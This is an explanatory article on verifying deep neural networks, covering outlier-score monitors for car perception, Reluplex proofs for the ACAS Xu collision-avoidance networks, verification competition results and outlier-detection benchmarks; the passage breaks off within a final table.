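# Outlier scores and other interpretability measures in the verification of deep neural networks

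## Why deep networks are hard to verify, and what an added measure is

Verifying a deep neural network means showing that it meets a stated requirement, for example that a car's camera software detects people on the road ahead. Engineers verify ordinary software by checking the code against a written specification and running tests. A deep network has little code to read. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and for many of its tasks nobody has managed to write a specification. Engineers therefore compute additional quantities alongside the network's output, such as a score for how much a camera image differs from the training images. How much a safety argument may rely on such a quantity depends on what it measures and which obstacles to verification it removes.

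### What a network computes

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the preceding layer by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies an activation function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of a layer together form a vector.

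*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. All biases are zero. In the first hidden layer the three sums are 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and x₂ − x₁. For the input (0, 1) they come to 1, −2 and 1, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 1. The second hidden layer computes 3, −2 and 8, which become 3, 0 and 8. On any given input, each ReLU is either on, passing its sum along, or off. For (0, 1) the pattern is on, off, on in both layers. While the pattern stays the same, the network is a linear function of its input, and all its nonlinear behaviour comes from switches between patterns.

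A classifier has one output neuron per class, and its label is the class whose neuron gives the largest number. Developers usually convert these numbers into shares with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by the total. Outputs of 2, 1 and 0 for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car" become 67%, 24% and 9%. The shares always add up to 100%, so a photograph of a deer also receives one of the three labels, possibly with a large share. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey from German research institutes and the car industry, reports that image classifiers often produce high-confidence predictions on data unlike their training data. A softmax share is therefore a poor guide to whether an input resembles the training data.

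Developers train a network on labelled examples, using an optimisation procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on those examples. No engineer chooses an individual weight or could say what it is for.

### Verification, specification and the safety case

The IEEE defines verification as confirmation by objective evidence that "specified requirements have been fulfilled". De Candido's doctoral dissertation, *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity* (2023), pairs this definition with a question from the software engineer Barry Boehm, "Am I building the product right?" Validation concerns whether it is the right product. The evidence for verification can be a proof, an analysis or a test. Formal verification is the strictest form, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Huang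 and colleagues reserve "verification" for methods with provable guarantees and treat testing separately, so a claim that a network is "verified" can mean different things.

Either way, verification needs a specification, which is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. At a higher level, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It breaks a broad claim ("the car brakes for pedestrians on dry roads in daylight") into narrower ones until each can be supported by a proof, a test result or an inspection. A safety case need not show that the system never fails, but it must give grounds for believing that failures are rare enough, and such grounds are hard to establish for a deep network.

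### Four difficulties

The requirement that a car detect every pedestrian within 80 metres is easy to understand but hard to express in terms of the network's input, which is a grid of brightness values. The same person produces different values depending on distance, clothing and what blocks the view. Henriksson (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, considers it infeasible to define the class "pedestrian" in pixels. Developers use labelled images instead. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suggest that some perception tasks may inherently resist specification, so that the training set takes the specification's place. The training set is a poor substitute because it gives the right output only for the images it contains.

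Some properties of a network can be stated exactly, such as that an output stays within a given range. Another is local robustness, which means that the label of one particular image does not change when every pixel changes by at most a small amount. These properties are worth proving, but they are much narrower than the sentence about pedestrians. A proof of local robustness around a thousand photographs does not establish how the network will behave on a new one.

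Even when a property is precisely defined, the number of internal cases makes it hard to prove. Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns. The toy network above has six ReLUs and 64 patterns. With 100 neurons, a tiny number by current standards, the count is about 10³⁰, which makes exhaustive case-splitting infeasible. A computer that checked a billion patterns a second would need about 40 trillion years.

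The count overstates the difficulty somewhat, because many patterns never occur. In the toy network, the first neuron of the first layer is on throughout the input range and the second is off, except at borderline inputs. The remaining inequalities leave four of the 64 patterns, few enough to prove on paper that, for example, the last neuron of the second hidden layer never exceeds 8. Verification programs use this kind of pruning, but Huang and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for simple constraints on inputs and outputs, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. In 2018 they found that proof methods either handled only small networks or relied on approximations.

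A third difficulty is that some techniques engineers have relied on for decades do not work on deep networks. A code reviewer can ask what each line of a program is for. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019), a literature review combined with workshops among Swedish automotive experts, notes that a network may consist of hundreds of millions of weights, and that source code review and exhaustive coverage testing do not apply to it. Coverage testing normally shows which lines of a program the tests have reached. A simple feedforward network runs the same multiplications and additions on every input, so a test with a single image can reach every line, and the tester learns almost nothing from it.

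ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, gives an idea of how many established methods this affects. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. From these ratings they derive a class from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous work. The part on software lists 75 techniques, 34 of them for single software units. Salay and colleagues reviewed the techniques and judged that about 40% do not apply to machine learning at all. On Henriksson's reading of their assessment, roughly two in three techniques for class D either do not apply or would need adapting. These figures reflect the judgement of three researchers, not a measurement, and the assessment predates the standard's 2018 edition.

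Fault injection shows what "adapting" involves. Engineers deliberately corrupt a value in a running program and check whether the system tolerates the error. In a network, corrupting one random weight among millions reveals almost nothing, and nobody can try all the combinations. Henriksson suggests a machine learning technique instead, which switches off randomly chosen neurons, runs the same image through the network many times, and takes the spread of the answers as an estimate of uncertainty. This substitute produces a number about one input rather than testing tolerance of faults.

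In a follow-up paper, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki adapted the software requirements one at a time and proposed new ones where they found gaps. Newer standards address machine learning by name, but Torc, a developer of self-driving trucks, writes in *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) that the standards it reviews mention the need for safe machine learning without prescribing specific techniques. CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, makes a similar complaint about ISO/PAS 8800, a recent document on AI in road vehicles.

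That leaves testing, and here the trouble is arithmetic. Suppose a network fails on an unknown share p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently from the same source that will supply the inputs in operation. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If every test has passed, how large could p still be? By convention, statisticians rule out values of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The limit lies where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

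p ≈ 3/n.

If a network passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. For a camera that delivers ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, a rate of 0.1% would allow 36 failures an hour. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure, and a single failure among them raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million. Retraining changes the weights, so testing has to start again.

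The rule also makes assumptions that testers usually can't meet. It treats tests as independent, but 3,000 consecutive frames of one street amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. The bound holds only for inputs like those tested. De Candido compared two public collections of recorded highway driving, in which networks had to predict lane changes, and found that the shift between the collections cut classification accuracy by up to 70%, though a casual observer might well have called them the same situation. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, call it infeasible to test on data that cover all potential real-world situations. Dangerous situations, such as a child running out from behind a van, are the ones recorded least often.

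### What an added measure contributes

An added measure is any quantity that engineers compute alongside a network's output to make the network's state or input easier to judge. It may be a record of each activation's normal range, a detector for a human concept, or a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations. The most common kind in car industry research is the outlier score, a number that should rise the more an input differs from the training data.

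Researchers call such inputs outliers, anomalies or out-of-distribution data, often using the terms interchangeably, as Houben and colleagues note. Henriksson distinguishes between an otherwise normal image spoiled by a scratch on the lens, an animal that belongs to none of the network's classes, and a whole driving situation that differs from anything in the training data. Strictly, "out-of-distribution" means that an input comes from a different source or situation than the training data.

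An outlier score addresses only the last of the four difficulties. It partially checks whether the inputs in operation resemble the inputs in the tests, a condition attached to every test result. It does not define a pedestrian, reduce the number of activation patterns, or give a code reviewer anything to read.

Engineers can use that check at different stages. During development, they search recordings for high-scoring images to find gaps in the training data. Henriksson also describes a "shadow mode", in which a vehicle on the road computes the score without being influenced by it, and unfamiliar scenes found this way become new test cases. At acceptance, when someone decides whether the system is good enough to release, the score can serve as evidence. For instance, a requirement may state what share of inputs from the operational design domain (the conditions the system was designed for)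 must score below a fixed limit.

In operation, the score becomes part of a monitor, a component that computes an added measure for each input and rejects or flags the output when the measure crosses a threshold. Some authors call it a supervisor or a safety cage. Borg and colleagues recommend safety cages for cars. If an unfamiliar image is missed during development, the team loses one useful training example, but on the road the same error may lead to a collision. A rejection helps only if something else, such as a driver or a second system, can take over, or if the car can slow down safely. The monitor also does not make the network itself more reliable. De Candido raises a related objection to "safety envelopes", sets of hand-written rules that block a dangerous manoeuvre before the car carries it out. These rules protect the system as a whole without examining whether the learned function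 is safe. Houben and colleagues expect that a safety argument for a complex system will often need a variety of mechanisms, because most mechanisms address one particular weakness.

Whether an outlier score counts as an interpretability measure depends on how strictly the term is defined. De Candido distinguishes models that are transparent by construction, such as a small decision tree, from explanations that developers produce afterwards, such as a heat map of the image regions that influenced an output. An outlier score shows only how far the current input lies from the training data, so it fits neither category. An engineer cannot tell from it why the network chose "pedestrian" or whether that was correct. Henriksson states that networks handle many outliers correctly and get some familiar inputs wrong.

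In some designs, such a score does explain the output. De Candido built a lane-change detector from several networks, each of which learns to reconstruct driving signals, and a set of explicit rules that turn the reconstruction errors into a decision. Because the rules use only these errors, an engineer can trace a decision back to the signal whose error crossed its threshold. A monitor that runs alongside an image classifier does not help produce the label, so its score cannot explain the label.

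### Counting a monitor's errors

A monitor raises a false alarm when it rejects a familiar input, and it misses an outlier when it accepts an unfamiliar one. The terms "false alarm" and "missed outlier" are less ambiguous than "true positive" and "false positive", which change meaning from author to author. Even within Henriksson's thesis, the positive inputs are the safe ones in one passage and the outliers in another.

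The following counts are invented. They describe a monitor at one threshold, with the number of wrong classifier outputs in brackets.

| Input | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 950 (19 wrong) | 50 (11 wrong) | 1,000 |
| Unfamiliar | 40 (30 wrong) | 160 (120 wrong) | 200 |
| All | 990 (49 wrong) | 210 (131 wrong) | 1,200 |

The 50 rejected familiar images are false alarms, a rate of 5%. The 40 accepted unfamiliar images are missed outliers, a rate of 20%. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system accepts the network's output, here 990 of 1,200, or 82.5%. For networks that label every pixel separately, engineers count pixels instead of images. The monitor reduces the error rate from 15% of all outputs to about 5% of accepted outputs, but it also discards 79 correct outputs. Of the 49 errors that remain, 19 are on familiar images, which a perfect outlier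 detector would also have accepted.

A stricter threshold would change the table, giving fewer missed outliers, more false alarms and lower coverage. To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar input. Suppose three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two outliers score 0.3 and 0.6. The outlier has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. The AUROC is convenient for ranking methods, but a safety engineer has to run the monitor at one threshold, where two scores with the same AUROC can produce quite different numbers of missed outliers.

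Neither the AUROC nor the two error rates depend on how common outliers are in operation. In the table, one image in six is unfamiliar, which is typical of an experiment but unlikely on a familiar commute. If only one image in 1,000 were unfamiliar on the road, the same monitor would raise 4,995 false alarms and make 80 correct rejections in 100,000 images. Fewer than 2% of the images it rejected would be unfamiliar.

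## A collision-avoidance network: what a formal proof establishes

A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, however rare, so its value, unlike a monitor's, does not depend on which inputs occur in operation. Researchers have produced such proofs for some small networks, including the prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

### Splitting on a ReLU by hand

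An example with two ReLUs shows how these proofs work. Let x lie between −1 and 1, let y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and suppose that y must never exceed 1.5. The quickest check adds the ranges of the two terms. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it allows both terms to reach 1 together, which would require x to be both positive and negative.

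Splitting on the sign of x removes the slack in the bound. If x is zero or more, ReLU(x) equals x and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, y = −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs and prove a tighter bound than the requirement.

In this example one split fixes both ReLUs, but in a larger network each ReLU may need its own split. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

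### What the ACAS Xu networks compute

The developers of ACAS Xu first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory of certified aircraft hardware. To replace the table, they trained 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tries to prove properties of these networks with a program of the same name.

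Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two other quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks runs. That network gives a score to each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second).

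Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none had produced a failure, the rule of three would bound the failure rate at about two in a million, provided the simulated encounters resembled real ones. The system could still give a wrong advisory at some combination of distance, angle and speed that no simulation included.

The team wrote ten properties. One concerns a head-on encounter. "Clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score if the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft at 960 feet a second or more, while the aircraft is flying at 980 feet a second or more. Another concerns consistency with the previous advisory. If that advisory was a weak left turn, vertical separation will last another 100 seconds, and the intruder is behind and to the right on a similar heading,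 the network should advise either another weak left turn or "clear of conflict".

### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, such as a head-on encounter in which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. It either returns such an input as a counterexample or proves the property by showing that none exists.

The program extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations with bounds on the variables. Simplex keeps a trial value for each variable and repeatedly corrects values that lie outside their bounds. A ReLU is not linear, so Reluplex represents it by two variables, the input sum and the output activation, and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input.

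Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with the same equations as the hand example and ask for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5. All variables start at 0. Reluplex raises y to 0.5, which forces the first ReLU's activation up to 0.5 while its incoming sum is still 0. It fixes this mismatch by raising the sum to 0.5 as well. To satisfy the equations, it then changes x to 0.5 and the second ReLU's sum to −0.5. All the bounds and both ReLU conditions now hold, so the search ends without a split.

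In a search for a y above 1.5, each repair would break something else, because no solution exists. Once Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the search into two branches, treating the ReLU as on in one and off in the other. If both branches end in a contradiction, the property holds. Each split also narrows the possible values of other neurons, which often fixes more ReLUs as on or off. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed all the others, so the program checked far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ cases.

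### Results in 2017

Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks the team applied it to, taking just under eight hours in total and 52,080 splits. It found a counterexample to the weak-left property after 11 hours. Simulations had already shown signs of this disagreement between the network and the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The team checked 171 combinations of a property and a network, covering ten properties. Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five, and the reported running times total about ten days. General-purpose solvers did far worse than Reluplex on eight simple test problems with a limit of four hours each. The best of these solvers, the commercial optimiser Gurobi, solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

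Nearly all of the 36 counterexamples concern one property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when a distant intruder is much slower than the aircraft. The property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team later decided the behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away. The requirement was at fault here, and a proof that the networks met it would have been only as informative as the requirement.

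### Why the worst case stays hard

Katz and colleagues also asked how hard it is, in general, to decide whether some input to a network within given linear limits produces an output within other given linear limits. They claimed that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

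Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, saw no reason to doubt the claim but found flaws in both halves of the proof. In the first half, Katz and colleagues used the input as the certificate, but an input consists of real numbers, and they set no limit on how many digits those could need. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on-off pattern of the ReLUs, which needs one bit per ReLU. Once the pattern is known, computers can quickly solve the linear problem that remains.

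The second half translates logic puzzles with true-or-false variables into networks, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Since a network's inputs can also take values in between, Katz and colleagues added a test meant to exclude them. For a small number ε, it requires

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε.

But x = 0.5 makes both terms zero, so it passes. Sälzer and Lange replaced the left-hand side with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. They also showed that the problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. The extended version of their article, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also gives the missing limit on the number of digits.

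The theorem still holds, but it describes the worst case over all networks, so a particular network can be easy to verify. Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much easier since 2017.

### Tightening bounds before splitting

Most of the progress has come from better bounds. In the hand example, adding ranges failed because it discarded x too early. Current verifiers keep x in the calculation by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, which joins the end points of its graph. Likewise, ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the requirement without a split.

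Many different lines fit below the graph. ReLU(x) is at least ax for any slope a between 0 and 1, and ReLU(−x) is at least −bx for any b in the same range. Choosing a = 1 and b = 0 gives y ≥ x, which guarantees only that y is at least −1. If a and b are equal, the terms cancel and give y ≥ 0, the best possible bound. Verifiers search for good slopes by gradient ascent, an optimisation procedure much like the one used in training.

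In deep networks, the lines usually give somewhat loose bounds. The verifier then splits a ReLU or an input's range in two, computes new bounds for each half, and continues with the halves that remain undecided. This procedure, called branch and bound, runs well on graphics processors because they can handle many of these parts at once.

Results from the annual competition for such programs roughly show how much each step contributes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a deliberately basic entrant that computes line bounds and never splits. With those bounds alone, it proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that the best tools proved.

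### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and the main track grew to 24 sets of problems, up from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted the year before in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The following table gives its results on five of the sets.

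| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |

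Two other tools also solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of just under two minutes per problem. The set includes a few combinations of properties and networks that Katz and colleagues left out, and these add to the number of counterexamples. Part of the speed-up since 2017 comes from faster hardware.

A high share of solved problems does not mean that the networks are safe. α,β-CROWN answered every question about the sentence classifiers, and most of the answers were counterexamples. The figures for the two photograph sets do not describe a typical image, because the organisers removed images that a simple bounding method could already handle. The winner solved 63% of a set of 60 problems that was chosen to include many hard cases and came from image networks trained to make proofs easier. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, which is small by the standards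 of current language models.

Verifiers themselves have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer, counting invalid counterexamples as wrong. α,β-CROWN gave one, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, an early prototype, gave 955, which its developer attributes in part to a late bug in its counterexample code. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. These counts probably miss some errors, because the organisers generally do not know the correct answer in advance. They can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or the problem was built with a known answer. They eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that others can check.

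### Properties of images

The head-on property describes distances, angles and speeds, which are the network's inputs. Nobody can write "a pedestrian is ahead" as limits on pixel values, so for image networks researchers mostly prove local robustness instead, allowing each pixel to change by at most δ.

Katz and colleagues tested the same property on an ACAS Xu network at five arbitrarily chosen inputs. At two of them, the advisory was stable for δ = 0.025, but Reluplex found a perturbation that changed it for δ = 0.05. A suitable tolerance therefore has to be set separately for each input, and results at five inputs don't establish robustness at others. They also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by running two copies of a network side by side. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and they succeeded only on small networks.

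Verifiers can handle only tiny tolerances for photographs. Ladner and colleagues report results for a network trained for provable robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images. The network labels 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of all test images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label is correct and does not change when every pixel shifts by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For a second network, trained for a tolerance of 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even the larger tolerance is only about 3% of the brightness range. Two photographs of the same street taken a minute apart differ by far more, so a proof for one does not carry over to the other. A network can also be robust around an image that it labels wrongly.

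The taxiing problems in the table work around the missing specification by using a second network, which generates images of the taxiway and feeds them to the network that steers the aircraft. The combined network takes the aircraft's position and heading plus two numbers that vary the scene, so a property can refer to the position directly. Nine of the 13 tools solved all 60 problems. Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and it is not evidence that a real camera would record anything close to them.

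### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds after every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two programs that run the same network on different processors may therefore produce slightly different scores, and either program may differ from the function in the proof.

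Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited this gap using image networks trained to be robust and a verifier called MIPVerify, which is meant to either prove robustness or find a counterexample. They started with an image for which the verifier had reported robustness and dimmed it until a further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million would have changed that result. Next they used the verifier to find the permitted variation with the smallest margin between the correct label and the closest competing label. Finally they made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of this variation, keeping those that reduced the margin, until rounding errors changed the label. They found failures for each of the five implementations they tested, all within the tolerance where the verifier had ruled them out.

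*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations around unaltered test images, so the problem is not limited to artificially dimmed ones. Still, both attacks search for cases where the margin is smaller than the rounding error. An ordinary input will rarely be such a case by chance, so the gap matters most when an attacker can choose the inputs.

The ACAS Xu proofs of 2017 have the same weakness, because Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored the equations when it exceeded one millionth. They state that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee them. Strictly speaking, a property they describe as "proved" is one for which a careful but inexact search found no violation.

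### Where these limits can be met

Each of these objections has a good answer for a network like those in ACAS Xu. An aviation engineer can read the limits in the head-on property and judge whether they describe the right encounters. The property also covers every encounter within those limits, so no one has to choose sample points. Another of the ten properties requires the network to give the all-clear when an intruder is far enough away. It covers distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet and nearly the whole range of speeds.

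An engineer can also handle rounding by proving that the gap between the correct advisory's score and every other score exceeds the largest possible rounding error, which is much easier to bound for 13,000 parameters than for millions. Jia and Rinard recommend verifiers that account for rounding, or networks that avoid it by computing with integers. PyRAT, one of the three tools that solved every ACAS Xu problem in 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. The competition ran it on a machine with a graphics processor, so its 186 answers alone do not show that this guarantee held.

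Even an exact proof would cover only the network. It would assume that the sensors measure the intruder's position correctly, and it would check only ten properties that people thought to write down. It would also consider one advisory at a time, whereas avoiding a collision takes a sequence of advisories and an aircraft that follows them. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an existing analysis of aircraft motion to check whether following the networks' advisories keeps aircraft apart. Some current tools, including CORA from the Technical University of Munich, can analyse a network together with the motion of the vehicle it controls.

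## Image classifiers: how outlier scores are computed and when they fail

Formal proofs cover little of what an image classifier does when there is no precise specification. Engineers can still compute an outlier score, because it uses numbers the network already produces. Three scores published between 2016 and 2018 are still used as baselines for the many that followed.

### Three early scores

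The simplest outlier score is one minus the largest softmax probability, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It is meant to be high for unfamiliar images, on the assumption that the network will give no class a clear lead. If a three-class network outputs 4, 1 and 0, the largest probability is 94% and the score is about 0.06. Outputs of 1.2, 1 and 0.8 give probabilities of 40%, 33% and 27%, and a score of about 0.60. The score ignores how strongly the network responds overall, because it depends only on the differences between the outputs. For example, outputs of 14, 11 and 10 also give 0.06.

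ODIN, by Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant, changes this calculation in two places. It divides the outputs by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax, which makes the shares more even. When T is very large, the largest of N shares is close to

1/N + (largest output − average output) / (N × T).

At a high temperature such as T = 1,000, the ranking of images depends on how far the top output rises above the average, and a close runner-up matters much less. Suppose an image that could show a cat or a dog has outputs of 5, 4.9 and 0, and another image has outputs of 2, 0 and 0. With ordinary softmax, their outlier scores are 0.48 and 0.21, so the ambiguous image looks less familiar. At T = 1,000 the order reverses, because the ambiguous image's top output is 1.7 above its average and the other's is only 1.33 above. Both scores are now close to 0.666, but thresholding depends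 only on their order.

ODIN also alters the image. It computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the largest share, moves the pixel a tiny step in that direction, and runs the network again. Liang and colleagues observed that this step tends to increase the largest share more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Engineers must choose the temperature and the size of the step.

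OpenMax, by Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult, adds a measure of the distance between an image's output vector and the average for a class. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*. OpenMax computes the average output vector for each class from the training images that the network labels correctly. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest distances between images and their class average. Bendale and Boult call the layer that holds these outputs the penultimate layer because they count softmax as the last one, but most later papers use the term for the layer before the outputs.

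For a new image, OpenMax multiplies each of the top outputs by a weight between 0 and 1, which is lower the more extreme the image's distance from that class's average. It adds the amounts removed to an extra "unknown" class. Suppose the outputs for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car" are 4, 1 and 0, and the image is so far from the average pedestrian that the "pedestrian" weight is 0.3, while the other weights are 1. The output for "pedestrian" falls to 1.2, and "unknown" receives 2.8. Softmax over the four numbers gives "unknown" 70% and "pedestrian" 14%, so OpenMax rejects the image, although its softmax score of 0.06 would have ranked it as very familiar.

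### The CIFAR-10 experiment

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the same study, tested all three scores on four networks. The team trained each network to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The outliers were 10,000 images each from Tiny ImageNet (photographs from 200 classes), SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View) and a generator of random pixels. The table gives the AUROC in percent for softmax, ODIN and OpenMax, in that order.

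| Network | Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 86.7 / 87.4 / 84.8 | 95.3 / 97.2 / 93.2 | 99.0 / 95.5 / 95.2 |
| VGG16 | 84.9 / 86.5 / 83.5 | 89.3 / 88.2 / 85.4 | 33.0 / 5.5 / 6.0 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 87.6 / 89.1 / 87.5 | 88.8 / 83.5 / 84.4 | 97.7 / 99.8 / 95.6 |
| Wide ResNet-40 | 86.5 / 87.8 / 85.4 | 89.5 / 89.4 / 86.5 | 83.8 / 83.5 / 87.5 |

DenseNet's AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 85–87%, but a threshold strict enough to reject 95% of those outliers also rejected 56–67% of the familiar images, depending on the score. This is partly because Tiny ImageNet includes animals and vehicles that also occur in CIFAR-10, so a monitor is arguably right to accept some of its images.

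The same explanation does not apply to the noise results for VGG16. All three scores ranked random pixels as more familiar than photographs, which Henriksson and colleagues attribute to noise activating the network more strongly than the training images did. On DenseNet, the same kind of noise was easy to detect. Reversing the ODIN score on VGG16 would raise its result on noise from 5.5% to 94.5%, but would lower its result on Tiny ImageNet from 86.5% to 13.5%, and nobody knows in advance which kind of outlier the network will receive.

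OpenMax may be better than these figures suggest. Its designers meant it to decide only whether "unknown" is the most probable class, whereas this experiment varied a threshold across the whole range of scores. Its rank also depends on how the network was trained. With Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, OpenMax had a higher AUROC than softmax in five of six training runs in the earlier version of the study, but softmax did better for all four networks in the extended version.

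The team also saved each network every ten passes through the training data and tested the scores on every saved copy. On Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC rose almost linearly with the network's accuracy. On SVHN only the worst results improved steadily, and on noise the results were scattered. Among copies whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the AUROC varied by up to 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and up to 20 on SVHN. Poor tuning cannot fully explain this, because the softmax score, which has no settings, also varied. VGG16's trouble with noise got worse late in training and was absent while its accuracy was between 85% and 92%. Two copies of a network with nearly the same accuracy can therefore still need separate tests of their monitors.

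An earlier study, *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019), reported an AUROC of 85.7% for the softmax score on VGG16 with Tiny ImageNet. The study counted every label given to an outlier as an error. A stricter threshold reduced the share of errors but never brought it to zero, because even the images with the lowest scores included errors.

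### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Most recent comparisons use OpenOOD, a shared set of networks, outliers and test code. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) extended it to large datasets such as ImageNet. OpenOOD separates near outliers, which resemble the training classes, from far ones. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare scores that engineers can add to a trained network. The table gives the AUROCs in percent.

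| Familiar images | Outliers | Softmax | ODIN | Best in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0 | 82.9 | 90.8 (bounding boxes) |
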